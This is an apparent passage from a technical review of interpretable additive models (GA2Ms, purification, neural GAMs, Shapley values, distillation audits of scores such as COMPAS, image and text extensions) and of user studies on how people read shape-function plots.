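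Adding pairwise terms to a GAM, which makes it a GA2M, reduced error by an average of 16% on five regression datasets and 19% on five classification datasets, close to the random forest's 17% and 21%. However, on the five datasets with the most features, each GA2M had 1,000 pairs, which is more heat maps than anyone would read. The results do not show that a GA2M with only ten pairs would do as well.

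An auditor can run FAST separately from the rest of training. InterpretML documents a function, *measure_interactions*, that returns the ranked pairs with their strengths. It accepts an existing model as a starting point, so the auditor can use it to look for pairs that a finished GAM has missed.

### One model, several sets of plots

Suppose a hospital model adds 1 to the score of patients who have both diabetes and kidney disease, and nothing for anyone else. This is the logical operation AND. Here are three ways to write it as a GA2M:

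| | Intercept | Each illness on its own plot (no, yes) | Heat map: neither | One illness | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Version 2 | 0 | 0, +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Version 3 | 0.25 | −0.25, +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

All three versions give a total of 1 to patients with both illnesses and 0 to everyone else. In version 2, for instance, a patient with both gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. But a reader of version 1 would conclude that neither illness matters by itself, while a reader of version 2 would see two dangerous illnesses and a heat map in which having either one lowers the risk.

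Lengerich and colleagues use tables like these to show that readers cannot tell from a heat map alone what kind of interaction a model contains. The same model has a heat map of AND in version 1 and of OR with a minus sign in version 2. If the model were OR, adding 1 for patients with at least one illness, the third version would have the same two single-feature plots. Only the intercept, which would be 0.75, and the signs in the heat map, which would be reversed, would differ.

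This ambiguity is in how to draw a single model, whose output for every possible patient is the same in each drawing. Concurvity is a different problem, in which the data are not enough to tell which of several models is right.

### How purification works

Version 3 is the purified form. Purification moves everything that a single-feature curve can express out of the heat map, in these steps:

1. Calculate the average of each row of the heat map, weighting each cell by the share of cases in it.
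2. Subtract each average from its row and add it to the curve of the row's feature at that value.
3. Do the same for the columns and the other feature's curve.
4. Repeat until every row and column averages zero.
5. Centre the curves, moving their averages into the intercept.

If all four combinations of illnesses are equally common, the row for patients with diabetes in version 1, which contains 0 and 1, averages 0.5. Moving this average to the diabetes curve leaves −0.5 and +0.5 in that row and zeros in the other. The two columns now average −0.25 and +0.25. Moving these averages to the kidney curve leaves a heat map of +0.25 and −0.25, and centring the diabetes curve completes version 3. Starting from version 2 gives the same result.

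One round is enough here because the cells have equal weights, but correlated features need more. Suppose that 40% of patients have both illnesses, 40% have neither, 10% have only diabetes, and 10% have only the other illness, so the correlation is 0.6. The first round moves 0.8 to the diabetes curve, and later rounds move part of it back, until each illness's curve differs by 0.5 between yes and no.

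Lengerich and colleagues state a general bound under which the amount left to move at least halves with each pass over the rows or columns. The bound is too optimistic when features are strongly correlated. In the example, each pass shrinks the remaining averages to 60% of their previous size, and at a correlation of 0.95 it would shrink them only to 95%. Backfitting slows down for the same reason. In Lengerich and colleagues' own tests, which used randomly generated weights, almost everything moved in the first pass. Checking that the rows and columns average zero is safer than relying on a fixed number of passes.

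The result is the model's functional ANOVA decomposition, a standard way to split a function into a constant, functions of one feature, functions of two features and so on. Each term must average zero over any one of its features while the others stay fixed. Of all such splits, this one leaves the least variance in the higher-order terms. It is unique unless the features are so dependent that one determines another.

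### The purified plots depend on the population

Since purification uses weighted averages, the same model has different purified plots in different populations. The hospital's AND model gives:

| Population | Diabetes, yes minus no | Kidney disease, yes minus no | Heat map value for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations equally common | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 20% have diabetes, 10% kidney disease, independently | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
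| 40% both, 40% neither, 10% each alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

In the second population, the plot for diabetes alone shows a small effect because few patients with diabetes also have kidney disease. The model is unchanged, so each patient gets the same score as before. A purified curve therefore depends on the population as well as the model, much like the zero line of a centred curve.

Lengerich and colleagues think the weights should come from the true distribution of the data, but this is seldom known. They tried three substitutes: equal weights for all cells, the proportions in the training data, and a mixture of the two. In *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*, Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024) first describe purification with equal weights, then present the weighted version as an alternative. Two programs can therefore produce different purified plots of the same model,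 so an auditor needs to know which weights each program used.

### How much do the plots of real models change?

The amount of change depends largely on how the model was trained. Lengerich and colleagues compared the standard GA2M with an XGBoost model whose trees are at most two splits deep. Both contain only curves and pairwise terms. The GA2M fits its curves first, so its pairwise terms fit only what the curves leave unexplained. XGBoost has no such order, and much of what belongs in the curves ends up in the heat maps.

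In intensive-care data, purification did not visibly change the GA2M's age curve, but it clearly changed the XGBoost model's. Blood urea nitrogen belonged to many pairs, and its curve changed substantially even in the GA2M. The curve's shape near a value of 50 also depended on the choice of weights. Fitting the curves before the pairwise terms therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it.

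For California house prices, the XGBoost model's heat map of latitude and longitude seemed to show that the most expensive homes were in the Pacific Ocean. This effect came from the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco, and purification removed it.

They also examined models of the COMPAS data. After purification, the XGBoost model's curves agreed much better with those of the other models. The paper reports in one place that the weights occasionally changed the sign of an effect, but in another that they changed only its strength. Most of these results are graphs without a measure of the change, so they show that purification can alter a conclusion but not how often it does.

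Purification made some curves more jagged because it moved irregularities into them that had been hidden in the heat maps. Lengerich and colleagues take this as a sign that tree-based models tend to fit noise in their pairwise terms.

The same problem can affect the design of an experiment. An earlier study used several kinds of artificial data to test whether random forests could detect interactions between gene variants. The formula for the "interaction only" data contained just the product of two variants, but after purification it has an effect of 0.5 for each variant as well as an interaction of 0.25. The "synergistic" data has the same interaction, but its single effects are three times as large. The results had seemed to show that random forests are poor at finding interactions. Lengerich and colleagues conclude instead that forests find an interaction more easily when its features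 also have strong effects of their own.

Adding pairwise terms can change the curves even before purification. In *NODE-GAM*, Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg (2021) trained several models on hourly bicycle rentals in Washington. In three models without pairwise terms, rentals seemed to increase as the temperature fell below about 11°C. The model with pairwise terms did not show this increase, a result the researchers thought more plausible.

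### How neural models choose their pairs

A neural GA2M can model each pair of features with a two-input network, but the training procedure must still select which pairs to include. *GAMI-Net* (Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto, 2020) uses FAST for this and keeps at most 20 pairs by default. It also removes any curve or pair that hardly improves accuracy on held-out data. A pair can enter the model only if at least one of its features has a curve that survived this pruning, a requirement called heredity.

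The heredity rule shortens the search but can exclude a real interaction, such as the product of two independent features centred on zero. Each feature's own curve is flat, so the model removes both curves and leaves the pair out of the search. But on the bank-marketing data that Yang and colleagues used, the model was the same with and without the rule.

GAMI-Net's pruning worked well in a simulation where six of 100 features affected the outcome. It kept the right six curves and two pairs. The EBM kept all 100 curves and 20 pairs, although the researchers had set the number of pairs. On 20 real datasets, neither model was consistently more accurate.

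Enouen and Liu (2022), in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, instead train an ordinary network and look for interactions in it. They first measure how strongly single features affect the network's output, then move on to pairs and larger groups, considering a group only if enough of its smaller subgroups had strong effects. This is also a form of heredity, but it can detect the product of two centred features. Changing either feature alters the network's output for most cases, so both count as strong even though their best additive curves are flat.

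Other models select pairs during training. NODE-GAM is built from decision trees trained by backpropagation. Each tree starts with a weighted mixture of all the features, and the weights concentrate during training until the tree uses only one or two features. Chang and colleagues see this as an advantage over methods that need a separate search for pairs.

It can still leave many plots, however. The paper reports 67 interactions for the bicycle data, which have 11 features, and 154 for the intensive-care data, which have 17. But 11 features form only 55 pairs, and 17 form only 136. The reported numbers match the total of all pairs, single-feature curves and the intercept (55 + 11 + 1 = 67 and 136 + 17 + 1 = 154), so both models apparently used every possible pair. The main text shows four heat maps from each.

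Kishimoto and colleagues, who fix the number of curves in advance, do the same for pairs. Their clothing-image data have 306,936 possible pairs. A model with 50 curves and 50 pairs was as accurate as a NAM with all 784 curves. It is also much easier to read, with 100 plots instead of 784, though each feature is a single pixel. With 500 curves and 500 pairs, accuracy rose from 86.3% to 89.5%, close to XGBoost's 89.8%. But on one of their other datasets, a model of that size was slightly less accurate than a NAM without pairs.

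### Keeping curves and heat maps apart

Neural models can also hide the effect of one feature in a heat map. NODE-GAM deals with this by purifying the finished model. GAMI-Net does it during training, with a penalty called marginal clarity. For a curve f₁(x₁) and a pairwise term f₁₂(x₁, x₂), the penalty is proportional to

| average over cases of f₁(x₁) · f₁₂(x₁, x₂) |

This is zero if the heat map is uncorrelated with the curve. *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (2023) points out that it is a soft constraint, unlike the limits on which terms can enter the model. Training can leave some overlap if that improves the fit.

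The penalty is also weaker than purification. It compares the heat map only with the learned curve, whereas purification removes every function of x₁ alone from the heat map. Suppose the age curve is a straight line and ages are spread evenly around the average. A U-shaped effect of age is uncorrelated with that line, so it could stay in the heat map without penalty. An auditor of a GAMI-Net can check for this by averaging each row and column of its heat maps.

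### Models that multiply curves

Wang (2025), in *Multiplicative-Additive Constrained Models*, avoids choosing pairs by giving each feature two curves. The model multiplies the first curves together, adds up the second curves, and then adds the two results:

score = m₁(x₁) · m₂(x₂) · … · m_K(x_K) + a₁(x₁) + a₂(x₂) + … + a_K(x_K)

The product lets all the features interact at once, but a model with K features still has only 2K curves to draw. With 46 features, a reader has 92 curves to look at and no heat maps.

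These plots have their own uniqueness problem. Multiplying m₁ by 100,000 and dividing m₂ by 100,000 leaves every prediction unchanged, but makes x₁ look far more important. Wang therefore divides each multiplied curve by its value at zero, so that every curve equals 1 at zero, and combines the values divided out into a constant in front of the product.

This fixes the scale, but with two features the curves are still not unique. For example, (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) is written with no separate additive part, but it equals 2(1 + x₁/2)(1 + x₂) − 1 − x₂, where the multiplied curves also equal 1 at zero. In the second form, the first curve has half the slope, and x₂ has an additional, falling additive curve.

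The curves are also harder to use because the effect of x₁ depends on the other features. If those stay fixed, the effect is α · m₁(x₁) + a₁(x₁), where α is the product of the other multiplied curves. Since α varies between patients, the effect of x₁ can be steeper, flatter or reversed from one patient to another. Wang draws ten curves per feature for different values of α and calls the result "semi-global" interpretability.

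The neural version of this model was more accurate than three neural GAMs, particularly in regression. But none of the three had pairwise terms, so the comparison does not show whether multiplying curves is better than adding a few heat maps.

### What is the effect of one feature?

In a GA2M, the effect of changing a feature is the change in its own curve plus the change in every heat map that includes it. If x₁ changes from u to v, the score changes by

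f₁(v) − f₁(u) + sum over its partners k of [f₁ₖ(v, xₖ) − f₁ₖ(u, xₖ)]

The pneumonia model pairs blood urea nitrogen with respiration rate, glucose and sodium. To see how a higher blood urea nitrogen level would change a patient's score, a doctor needs its curve, at least three heat maps and the patient's values for the other three measurements. Most of the 46 features need only their own plot, because the model's ten pairs can involve at most 20 of them. An EBM with three times as many pairs as features is much harder to read, since each feature belongs to six pairs on average.

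Purification does not change the result of this calculation. In all three versions of the hospital model, diabetes adds 1 to the score of a patient with kidney disease and 0 to anyone else's. An auditor who asks how a specific change affects one patient's score can therefore use any exact set of plots. Purification matters when she wants to know what a feature does in general, or which terms are most important.

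Heat maps are easy to misread because they show corrections to the curves. In the intensive-care model of Chang and colleagues, the heat map for age and bilirubin lowers the score of patients over 80 with high bilirubin. These patients are still at very high risk. The separate curves for age and bilirubin already add a lot to their score, and the heat map subtracts part of that.

The pneumonia model's heat map for age and cancer also has to be read together with the age curve. Caruana and colleagues read the heat map as showing that, among cancer patients, risk is highest for the youngest and declines with age. But the age curve, which also applies to cancer patients, rises by about 0.6 between 50 and 86, while the heat map's colour scale runs only from about −0.2 to +0.5. Their total risk may therefore not fall by much, if at all.

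*Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* gives each feature a single number, the contribution from its own curve plus half of each pairwise term that includes it. For a patient with both illnesses, in the population where all combinations are equally common, that is 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375 for each illness. Adding the intercept of 0.25 gives a score of 1. In the population where the illnesses are rarer, the same patient and model give 0.44 for diabetes and 0.54 for kidney disease. The numbers always add up to the score, but they don't show that neither illness alone would have raised it.

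### Terms with three or more features

A heat map shows two features on its axes and their contribution as colour, which leaves no room for a third feature. One can draw a separate heat map for each interval of the third feature, but ten intervals require ten heat maps for a single term. The 46 features of the pneumonia data form 15,180 possible three-feature terms.

The tables also grow quickly. With 256 intervals per feature, a pairwise term has 65,536 cells, a three-way term has 16.8 million and a four-way term has 4.3 billion. Purification moves the averages of a three-way term into pairwise terms, and then from those into the curves. According to *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*, purification becomes difficult and sometimes impossible with four or more features. Most of the cells would also be empty, so the weights would be guesses.

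Leaving these terms out reduces accuracy more on some datasets than on others. Enouen and Liu tested their networks on 32,254 intensive-care cases with 30 features. The AUC was 0.848 with curves alone, 0.855 with pairs and 0.856 with groups of three. Allowing groups of five did not raise it further, and an ordinary network reached only 0.844. The differences were larger on the Higgs dataset of 11 million simulated particle collisions. Chang and colleagues found an error rate of 29.7% for NODE-GAM without pairs, 25.7% with pairs and 21.0% for the unrestricted version, which suggests that many of the interactions involve more than two features.

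## Can shape-function plots explain other deep networks, images or text?

A shape-function plot is exact because each function in a GAM has only one input. Most deep networks contain no such functions, so there is nothing to plot directly. Researchers have tried to extend the plots by computing curves from a trained network's predictions, by training a GAM to imitate the network, and by using a network to turn images or text into features for a GAM. Each approach produces readable plots that leave out part of the computation. The first leaves out interactions, the second leaves out the GAM's errors in imitating the network, and the third leaves out the network that produces the features.

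### Shapley values and shape functions

SHAP, the popular explanation method mentioned earlier, divides a prediction among the features by their Shapley values. The hospital model that adds 1 to the score of patients with both diabetes and kidney disease, and nothing for anyone else, shows how this works. Suppose all four combinations of the illnesses are equally common. For a patient with both:

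1. Before either illness is known, the expected score is the average, 0.25.
2. If diabetes comes first, the expected score rises to 0.5, a gain of 0.25. Kidney disease then raises it to 1.
3. If kidney disease comes first, the expected score again rises to 0.5, and diabetes adds the remaining 0.5.
4. The Shapley value of diabetes is its average gain over the two orders, (0.25 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.375.

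Kidney disease also gets 0.375. For a patient with diabetes and healthy kidneys, the same calculation gives diabetes 0.125. A plot of Shapley values against diabetes would therefore show two heights at "yes", which no single curve can reproduce.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, explain where the two heights come from. They split the model into curves, pairwise terms and larger terms, much as purification does. The Shapley value of feature i is

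f_i + ½ · (all pairwise terms with i) + ⅓ · (all three-way terms with i) + …

For diabetes, the Shapley value is 0.25 from the curve, plus or minus 0.125 from the heat map. If a model has no interactions, every term after f_i is zero, so the Shapley value equals the shape function.

Bordt and von Luxburg checked this by running the standard SHAP software on a GAM trained on American census data about travel. The software only approximates Shapley values, but its results for one feature lay almost exactly on the model's curve. They also examined a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training cases, on income data. Its Shapley values for age were scattered, because people of the same age received different values depending on their other features.

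### Which Shapley values recover the curves?

There are several kinds of Shapley value, because there are several ways to define the expected score when only some features are known. This definition is called the value function. To produce a decomposition like the one above, it has to return the model's prediction when all the features are known, and otherwise depend only on the known ones. The two most common versions both do this:

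- The interventional version fills in the unknown features with values from the whole population, whatever the known features are.
- The observational version fills them in with values typical of cases that share the known features.

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the interventional version recovers the curves of any GAM, even if its features are correlated. The observational version is guaranteed to do so only if the features are independent. Their counterexample is the GAM f = x₁ + x₂, with correlated features that average zero. At a correlation of 0.8, a case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 has interventional values of 1 and 0, which match the curves. Its observational values are 1.4 and −0.4. The second is negative because the expected x₂ is 0.8 when x₁ is 1, so an x₂ of 0 is lower than expected.

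An auditor who wants to know what the model computes therefore needs the interventional version. This version can evaluate the model on impossible combinations of features, a weakness it shares with partial dependence plots. Its one-feature terms are centred partial dependence curves.

Extended versions of Shapley values report the effects of feature pairs or larger groups separately, and can recover a GA2M. Computing them soon becomes impractical because the number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to recover artificial checkerboard patterns using up to a million samples per estimate. They could measure a three-way interaction precisely, but could only detect that a seven-way one existed. With too few samples, the estimates showed simpler interactions that did not exist.

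How heavily a model relies on interactions is a poor guide to its accuracy. On four small datasets, the nearest-neighbour classifier relied heavily on interactions but tended to be less accurate than a GAM with no interactions.

### Checking for hidden interactions

The four-point test for additivity described earlier can be used to check a Shapley plot with little computation. Di Cecco shows that holding one case fixed and averaging the residual Q over many partner cases gives the sum of all the interaction terms involving the chosen feature. For diabetes in a patient with both illnesses, the average is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25, which is the heat map's value. If the average is near zero for every case, the feature's interventional Shapley values can be read as a shape function.

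Enouen and Liu (2025) propose a different test in *InstaSHAP*. They train a GAM on the same data as the black box and check whether it is as accurate. If it is, they argue, SHAP can generally be trusted on that dataset. On hourly bicycle rentals, a neural network left 6.6% of the variance unexplained, while a GAM with only curves left 17.4%. In predicting which trees cover a piece of land, the network was right 80.4% of the time and the GAM 72.4%. One-feature explanations are therefore inadequate for both datasets. Adding a few interaction terms made the GAM slightly more accurate than the network on both, so there was little reason to explain the network rather than replace it with the GAM.

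Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. Enouen and Liu use observational Shapley values, which do not match a GAM's curves for x₁ + x₂ even though the GAM would fit that function perfectly. A GAM can also match a network's accuracy while computing a different function, as the models with different race curves did.

### Training a GAM to imitate a network

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers usually do this to replace a large model with a faster one. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) used it to explain neural networks. They ran the network on a set of cases and fitted a GAM to its scores rather than to the real outcomes.

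Several experiments suggest that the student's curves reflect what the teacher learned. The researchers added 1 to the outcome of every bicycle-rental case with a humidity between 55 and 65 and retrained the teacher, and a bump of about that size appeared in the student's humidity curve. They also trained a teacher on pneumonia data in which experts had divided measurements into ranges. The student's inputs were only the original measurements, yet its curves had steps at the boundaries between the experts' ranges.

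The student's plots are exact for the student, but how well they describe the teacher depends on how closely the two models agree, which varied greatly. For loan scores, the typical difference between student and teacher was 1.7 points, compared with 3.9 for a sum of partial dependence curves and 4.8 for averaged SHAP values. For bicycle rentals, the student was hardly closer to the network than the partial dependence curves were (0.92 against 0.94). The network's error was 0.38 and the student's was 0.98, so the student's plots left out much of what made the network accurate. Adding pairwise terms reduced the student's error to 0.60. One of these terms showed that demand peaks at commuting times on working days and around midday on weekends.

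The student's curves can still suggest what to look for in the teacher. In a credit dataset, experts had specified whether each of 16 features should raise or lower the prediction. The student's curves agreed for 15 of them, but the curve for months since the most recent account rose when it should have fallen. Tan and colleagues then changed this feature in the teacher's inputs. The prediction rose for 70% of the cases, which confirms the problem but also shows that the curve is wrong about many individuals.

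Konstantinov and Utkin (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning with an Ensemble of Gradient Boosting Machines*, also use imitation to explain single predictions. Their method creates artificial cases close to the one being explained, scores them with the black box, and fits a GAM to those scores. It resembles LIME but fits curves instead of straight lines, and the curves apply only near that case.

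### Auditing a score without access to the model

An outside auditor often can't submit new cases to a commercial model. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) describe an audit that needs only existing records containing each person's features, the score they received and what later happened to them:

1. Train a GAM to predict the score. This is the mimic model.
2. Train a second GAM of the same kind, on the same people and features, to predict the real outcome.
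3. Subtract the second model's curves from the first's, and look for differences larger than the confidence intervals allow.

If the score does not increase linearly with the log-odds of the outcome, the auditor has to rescale it first, or the two sets of curves will not be comparable.

The method worked in two cases where the researchers could check the answer. A published rule for predicting whether a person stopped by New York police had a weapon gives 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point each for two others. The mimic model recovered these numbers and assigned zero to the other features. The Chicago police released a score for the risk of being involved in a shooting, along with 16 features, and said the score used only eight of them. The mimic model's curves were flat for the other eight, including race and sex. The outcome model's curves for those eight were not flat, so they contained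 information that the score did not use.

For COMPAS, the mimic and outcome models agreed closely on how the number of prior offences relates to risk, but they disagreed about defendants aged 18 and 19. The mimic model rated these defendants as low-risk, although the outcomes suggested they had the highest risk of any age. It also gave higher scores to Black defendants and women, and lower scores to white defendants and men, than the outcomes suggested. Tan and colleagues note that the recorded outcomes may reflect discrimination.

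These curves are much weaker evidence about COMPAS than about the mimic model. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the mimic model's typical error was 2 points. A random forest did no better, so the additive form was not the main cause of the error. Training the mimic model on 3,000 more people reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98.

The researchers suspected that COMPAS used information missing from the public records and devised a test for this. If a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome, the mimic and outcome models should tend to make large errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores.

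Omitted variable bias also makes the race curve ambiguous. The mimic model's curve for race may include the effect of a feature missing from the data, even if COMPAS never received the defendant's race.

### Why pixels and words make poor features

A GAM works best with features that mean the same thing in every case, such as age. The pixel at row 40, column 60 may be part of a bird's wing in one photograph and part of the sky in the next, and the fifth word of a review can be any word. A curve for such a feature would show its contribution to the model's output exactly, but it would average over unrelated situations.

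The information in an image or a sentence also lies mostly in combinations of pixels or words. For example, an edge occurs wherever two neighbouring pixels differ. If each pixel is independently black or white with equal probability, both pixels' curves are flat, as they were for the product of two uncorrelated features. Similarly, "not" turns "good" into criticism but "bad" into mild praise, so no fixed contribution for "not" is right in both phrases.

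Additive models can still predict well from simple inputs of this kind, as the spam and clothing-image models described earlier did. But the clothing model has 784 brightness curves, one for each pixel, and people can't learn much about shirts by reading them.

Ordinary photographs are harder. Enouen and Liu modified ResNet-50, a standard image network, so that it added up separate contributions from small patches of a bird photograph. They then allowed each contribution to depend on larger blocks of patches:

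| Model | Correct species (of 200) | Correct family (of 37) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over single patches | 33.2% | 53.7% |
| Sum over blocks of 2 × 2 patches | 45.8% | 66.3% |
| Sum over blocks of 3 × 3 patches | 46.8% | 66.8% |
| Unrestricted ResNet-50 | 65.0% | 81.8% |

The researchers take the gap as strong evidence that SHAP oversimplifies what the unrestricted network does with these images. Some of the gap may come from how they built the additive versions, and they acknowledge that another design might do better. Even the additive versions have no shape-function plots. An auditor can see how much a patch adds to the score for a species, but cannot draw that amount as a curve because a patch contains many pixels.

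### Adding a photograph to a NAM

Reuter, Thielmann and Saefken (2024), in *Neural Additive Image Model*, combine ordinary features with a picture. The model is a NAM with one extra term:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + … + f_K(x_K) + f_img(E(image))

Here E is an encoder, a network that compresses the image into a list of numbers called a code, and f_img is another network that turns the code into a contribution. The curves for the ordinary features are as exact as in any NAM. The image term has no single input to plot, so the researchers use a decoder, which turns codes back into pictures:

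1. Encode two images.
2. Calculate a series of codes that lead in equal steps from one to the other.
3. Decode each one into a picture, and use f_img to calculate its contribution.
4. Plot the contributions above the row of pictures.

They tested this on artificial images of a white square whose horizontal position affected the outcome. The plots reproduced a straight-line effect with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match, and a steeply curved effect with an R² of 0.88.

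Their main application predicts the price of Airbnb rentals from the host's profile photograph and features such as the number of bedrooms. In Cape Town, adding the photograph raised the share of variance explained from 41% to 48%. To examine one characteristic at a time, they used a database of celebrity faces with labels such as "attractive" and "chubby". A simple classifier finds the direction in which the codes of faces with and without a label differ, and the method then shifts a host's code that way. Shifting all the hosts' codes towards "attractive" raised the predicted prices.

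Reuter and colleagues state that their plots explain the model perfectly even where the model has failed to learn the real pattern. This is true of the ordinary features, but an image plot covers only one path through the possible codes. Because f_img can combine all the numbers in a code, the effect of looking older may differ from one face to another. Any slice through a non-additive model has this problem. A path between two faces can also change skin colour and hair colour together. The "attractive" direction is whichever one the classifier found in the labelled photographs, and it may include other traits.

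### Adding up named concepts

*MulTaBench* (2026), a benchmark for data that mix tables with images or text, notes that tabular models need their inputs as columns, so images and text must be compressed first. If each column has a name that people understand, a GAM can draw a curve for it. For example, a network could score a chest X-ray from 0 to 1 for concepts such as "fluid around the lung" and "enlarged heart". A GAM could then add the contributions of these scores to those of age and blood pressure.

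Suppose the first network gives a patient a fluid score of 0.9, and the GAM's curve adds 1.2 to the log-odds of death at that value. An auditor can verify the 1.2 and the rest of the sum by hand, but the plots don't show why the score was 0.9. The network may have detected fluid, or it may have detected the portable X-ray machine that the hospital uses for its sickest patients. In the second case, the curve labelled "fluid" would partly show the effect of being very ill.

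Training the two parts together to predict deaths can make the problem worse, because the concept network can learn to put any useful information into its scores, whatever the scores are called. An auditor can compare the scores with radiologists' judgements on new X-rays, and test whether they change when something irrelevant in the image changes. The readable sum does not make these tests easier, because the network being tested is still opaque.

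### Text and large language models

There seems to be no established way to draw shape-function plots of a large language model itself. Recent work instead applies feature-level explanations to a smaller model that uses features the language model has extracted from a text.

*LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026) has a language model turn text into features that people can understand. A second model combines these with the ordinary tabular columns, and SHAP is used to explain its predictions. On every dataset, the most influential feature came from the language model. The paper describes the explanations as transparent audit trails, but they show only how much the language model's feature values mattered to a prediction, not how it chose them.

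A simple second model can get much of the value of such features. In *Long Text to Predictive Features* (2026), they raised the AUC of logistic regression by 0.048, nearly as much as the 0.053 gain for XGBoost. Logistic regression is the simplest kind of GAM, so a GAM with curves could presumably use them too. The method searches for programs that compute the features. If a program is ordinary code that does not call a language model, an auditor can read and rerun it, which removes much of the opacity.

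Other research looks inside the networks. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) aims to identify the effects of single features in transformers, the type of network behind language models, but it deals with transformers for tabular data. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) searches the internal activity of text classifiers, including versions of Llama and Mistral, for concepts that influence their decisions. It compares methods that each look for 20 concepts and measure their influence, but don't produce a curve for each concept.

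*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) comes closest to finding an additive structure in a language model. It argues, from a theoretical model of how text arises, that the internal representation is approximately a weighted sum of terms, each the logarithm of the probability that the text has some property, such as a positive sentiment or a particular topic. Even if this is right, a graph could show only how each probability affects the sum. The network's calculation of that probability from the whole text would be as hard to interpret as before.

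## Can people read the plots correctly, and do they meet the needs of an audit?

People can usually read a value off a shape-function plot, but many misunderstand what the value means or overlook errors that are visible in the plot. Reading values, interpreting them and spotting errors are separate skills, so a study that measures only one can make the plots look better or worse than they are. An audit also needs information that these plots don't show, such as how often the model is wrong about each group of people.

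### Reading a curve

Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, tested twelve doctors at a German university hospital. The doctors watched a ten-minute video about GA2Ms, then answered questions about a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The researchers chose four of the model's 34 curves and four of its 34 heat maps. Half of these eight plots agreed with medical knowledge and half contradicted it.

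When the doctors looked up the risk for a given value, or a value for a given risk, they were right 91% of the time. Most mistakes were rounding errors or slips such as reading the neighbouring step. They also judged 30 statements about the shapes, such as whether risk is lowest at about 20 breaths per minute, and got 83% right, compared with 50% expected from guessing. When asked how sure they were that they understood a plot, their median answer was "certain", although they misjudged about five statements each on average. With about four statements per plot, a doctor would judge all of a plot's statements correctly about half the time if the mistakes were independent.

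The doctors did about equally well with curves and heat maps. They complained about risks that fluctuate with small changes in a feature, steps too narrow to see, and heat maps with faint colours. The researchers left out the histograms and error bands to keep the test simple, so we don't know whether the doctors would have recognized an unreliable part of a curve.

The doctors also decided whether the final model should include each plot. Their agreement was no better than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.01 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Some accepted most of the plots and would have treated the predictions with caution, while others accepted only plots that matched their medical knowledge. Because competent readers apply different criteria for rejecting a curve, auditors need to set theirs in advance.

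### Understanding the score

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Each saw either the plots of an EBM or SHAP charts for a boosted-tree model. Both models were trained on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The EBM group read their charts more accurately than the SHAP group, with more confidence and less effort.

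However, few people in either group understood the vertical axis of the one-feature plots. Only 1.9% explained it accurately, and another 7.5% were partly right. About 43% just repeated the axis label, and 48% did not understand it at all. Many thought the score was the model's prediction or the person's actual outcome. Someone with this misunderstanding might read a contribution of +0.8 in log-odds as a risk of 80%.

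To predict the model's output, a reader also has to combine the contributions. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) tested this with 119 practitioners. Participants saw a chart of the contributions for one person, with the prediction cut off, and were asked what the model had predicted and why. The correct answer was an income above $50,000, because the positive contributions outweighed the negative ones. One tempting wrong answer cited the large negative intercept. Four other questions covered tasks such as choosing a feature to drop and finding a change that would reverse a prediction.

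The 24 people with EBM plots got 44% of the five questions right. Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would have got 40%. A comparison group of 25 people, who had a boosted-tree model and no ready-made plots, got 59% right but took 20 minutes, compared with 4 for the EBM group.

This does not show that people learn more without plots. The comparison group could write their own code to analyse the model, and they opened twice as many hints, at least one of which contained a chart the other groups had from the start. The researchers think ready-made charts encourage people to settle for the first plausible answer. An interactive dashboard for the same kind of GAM did not help its users, who got 41% right and found the task harder.

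### Spotting planted errors

Before their survey, Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists explore the census model, six with EBM plots and five with SHAP. The researchers had built six common problems into the data and the questions:

| Problem | Found by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Age replaced by the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
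| Education included twice, in different forms | 3 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| Data from 1994 used to judge people today | 10 |
| Too few misclassified cases to suggest improvements | 8 |

The scoring was generous, since any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as finding a problem. Even so, participants found the first four problems, the only ones that required careful reading of a one-feature plot, in just 11 of 44 chances (25%).

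The false ages created a spike at 38, much as missing lung measurements caused a dip in the intensive-care data. One EBM user noticed the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The discoveries described earlier came mostly from researchers who were looking for anomalies and could ask doctors about them. A reader who expects the model to be sound may explain such an anomaly away.

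### Trusting the model

In the survey, about half the participants saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. People who saw these charts had less confidence in the model, and the EBM users became more sceptical than the SHAP users. But the manipulation made no significant difference to how ready they thought the model was for use. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated it as more ready than not. People with more experience, and those who read the charts more accurately, gave lower ratings.

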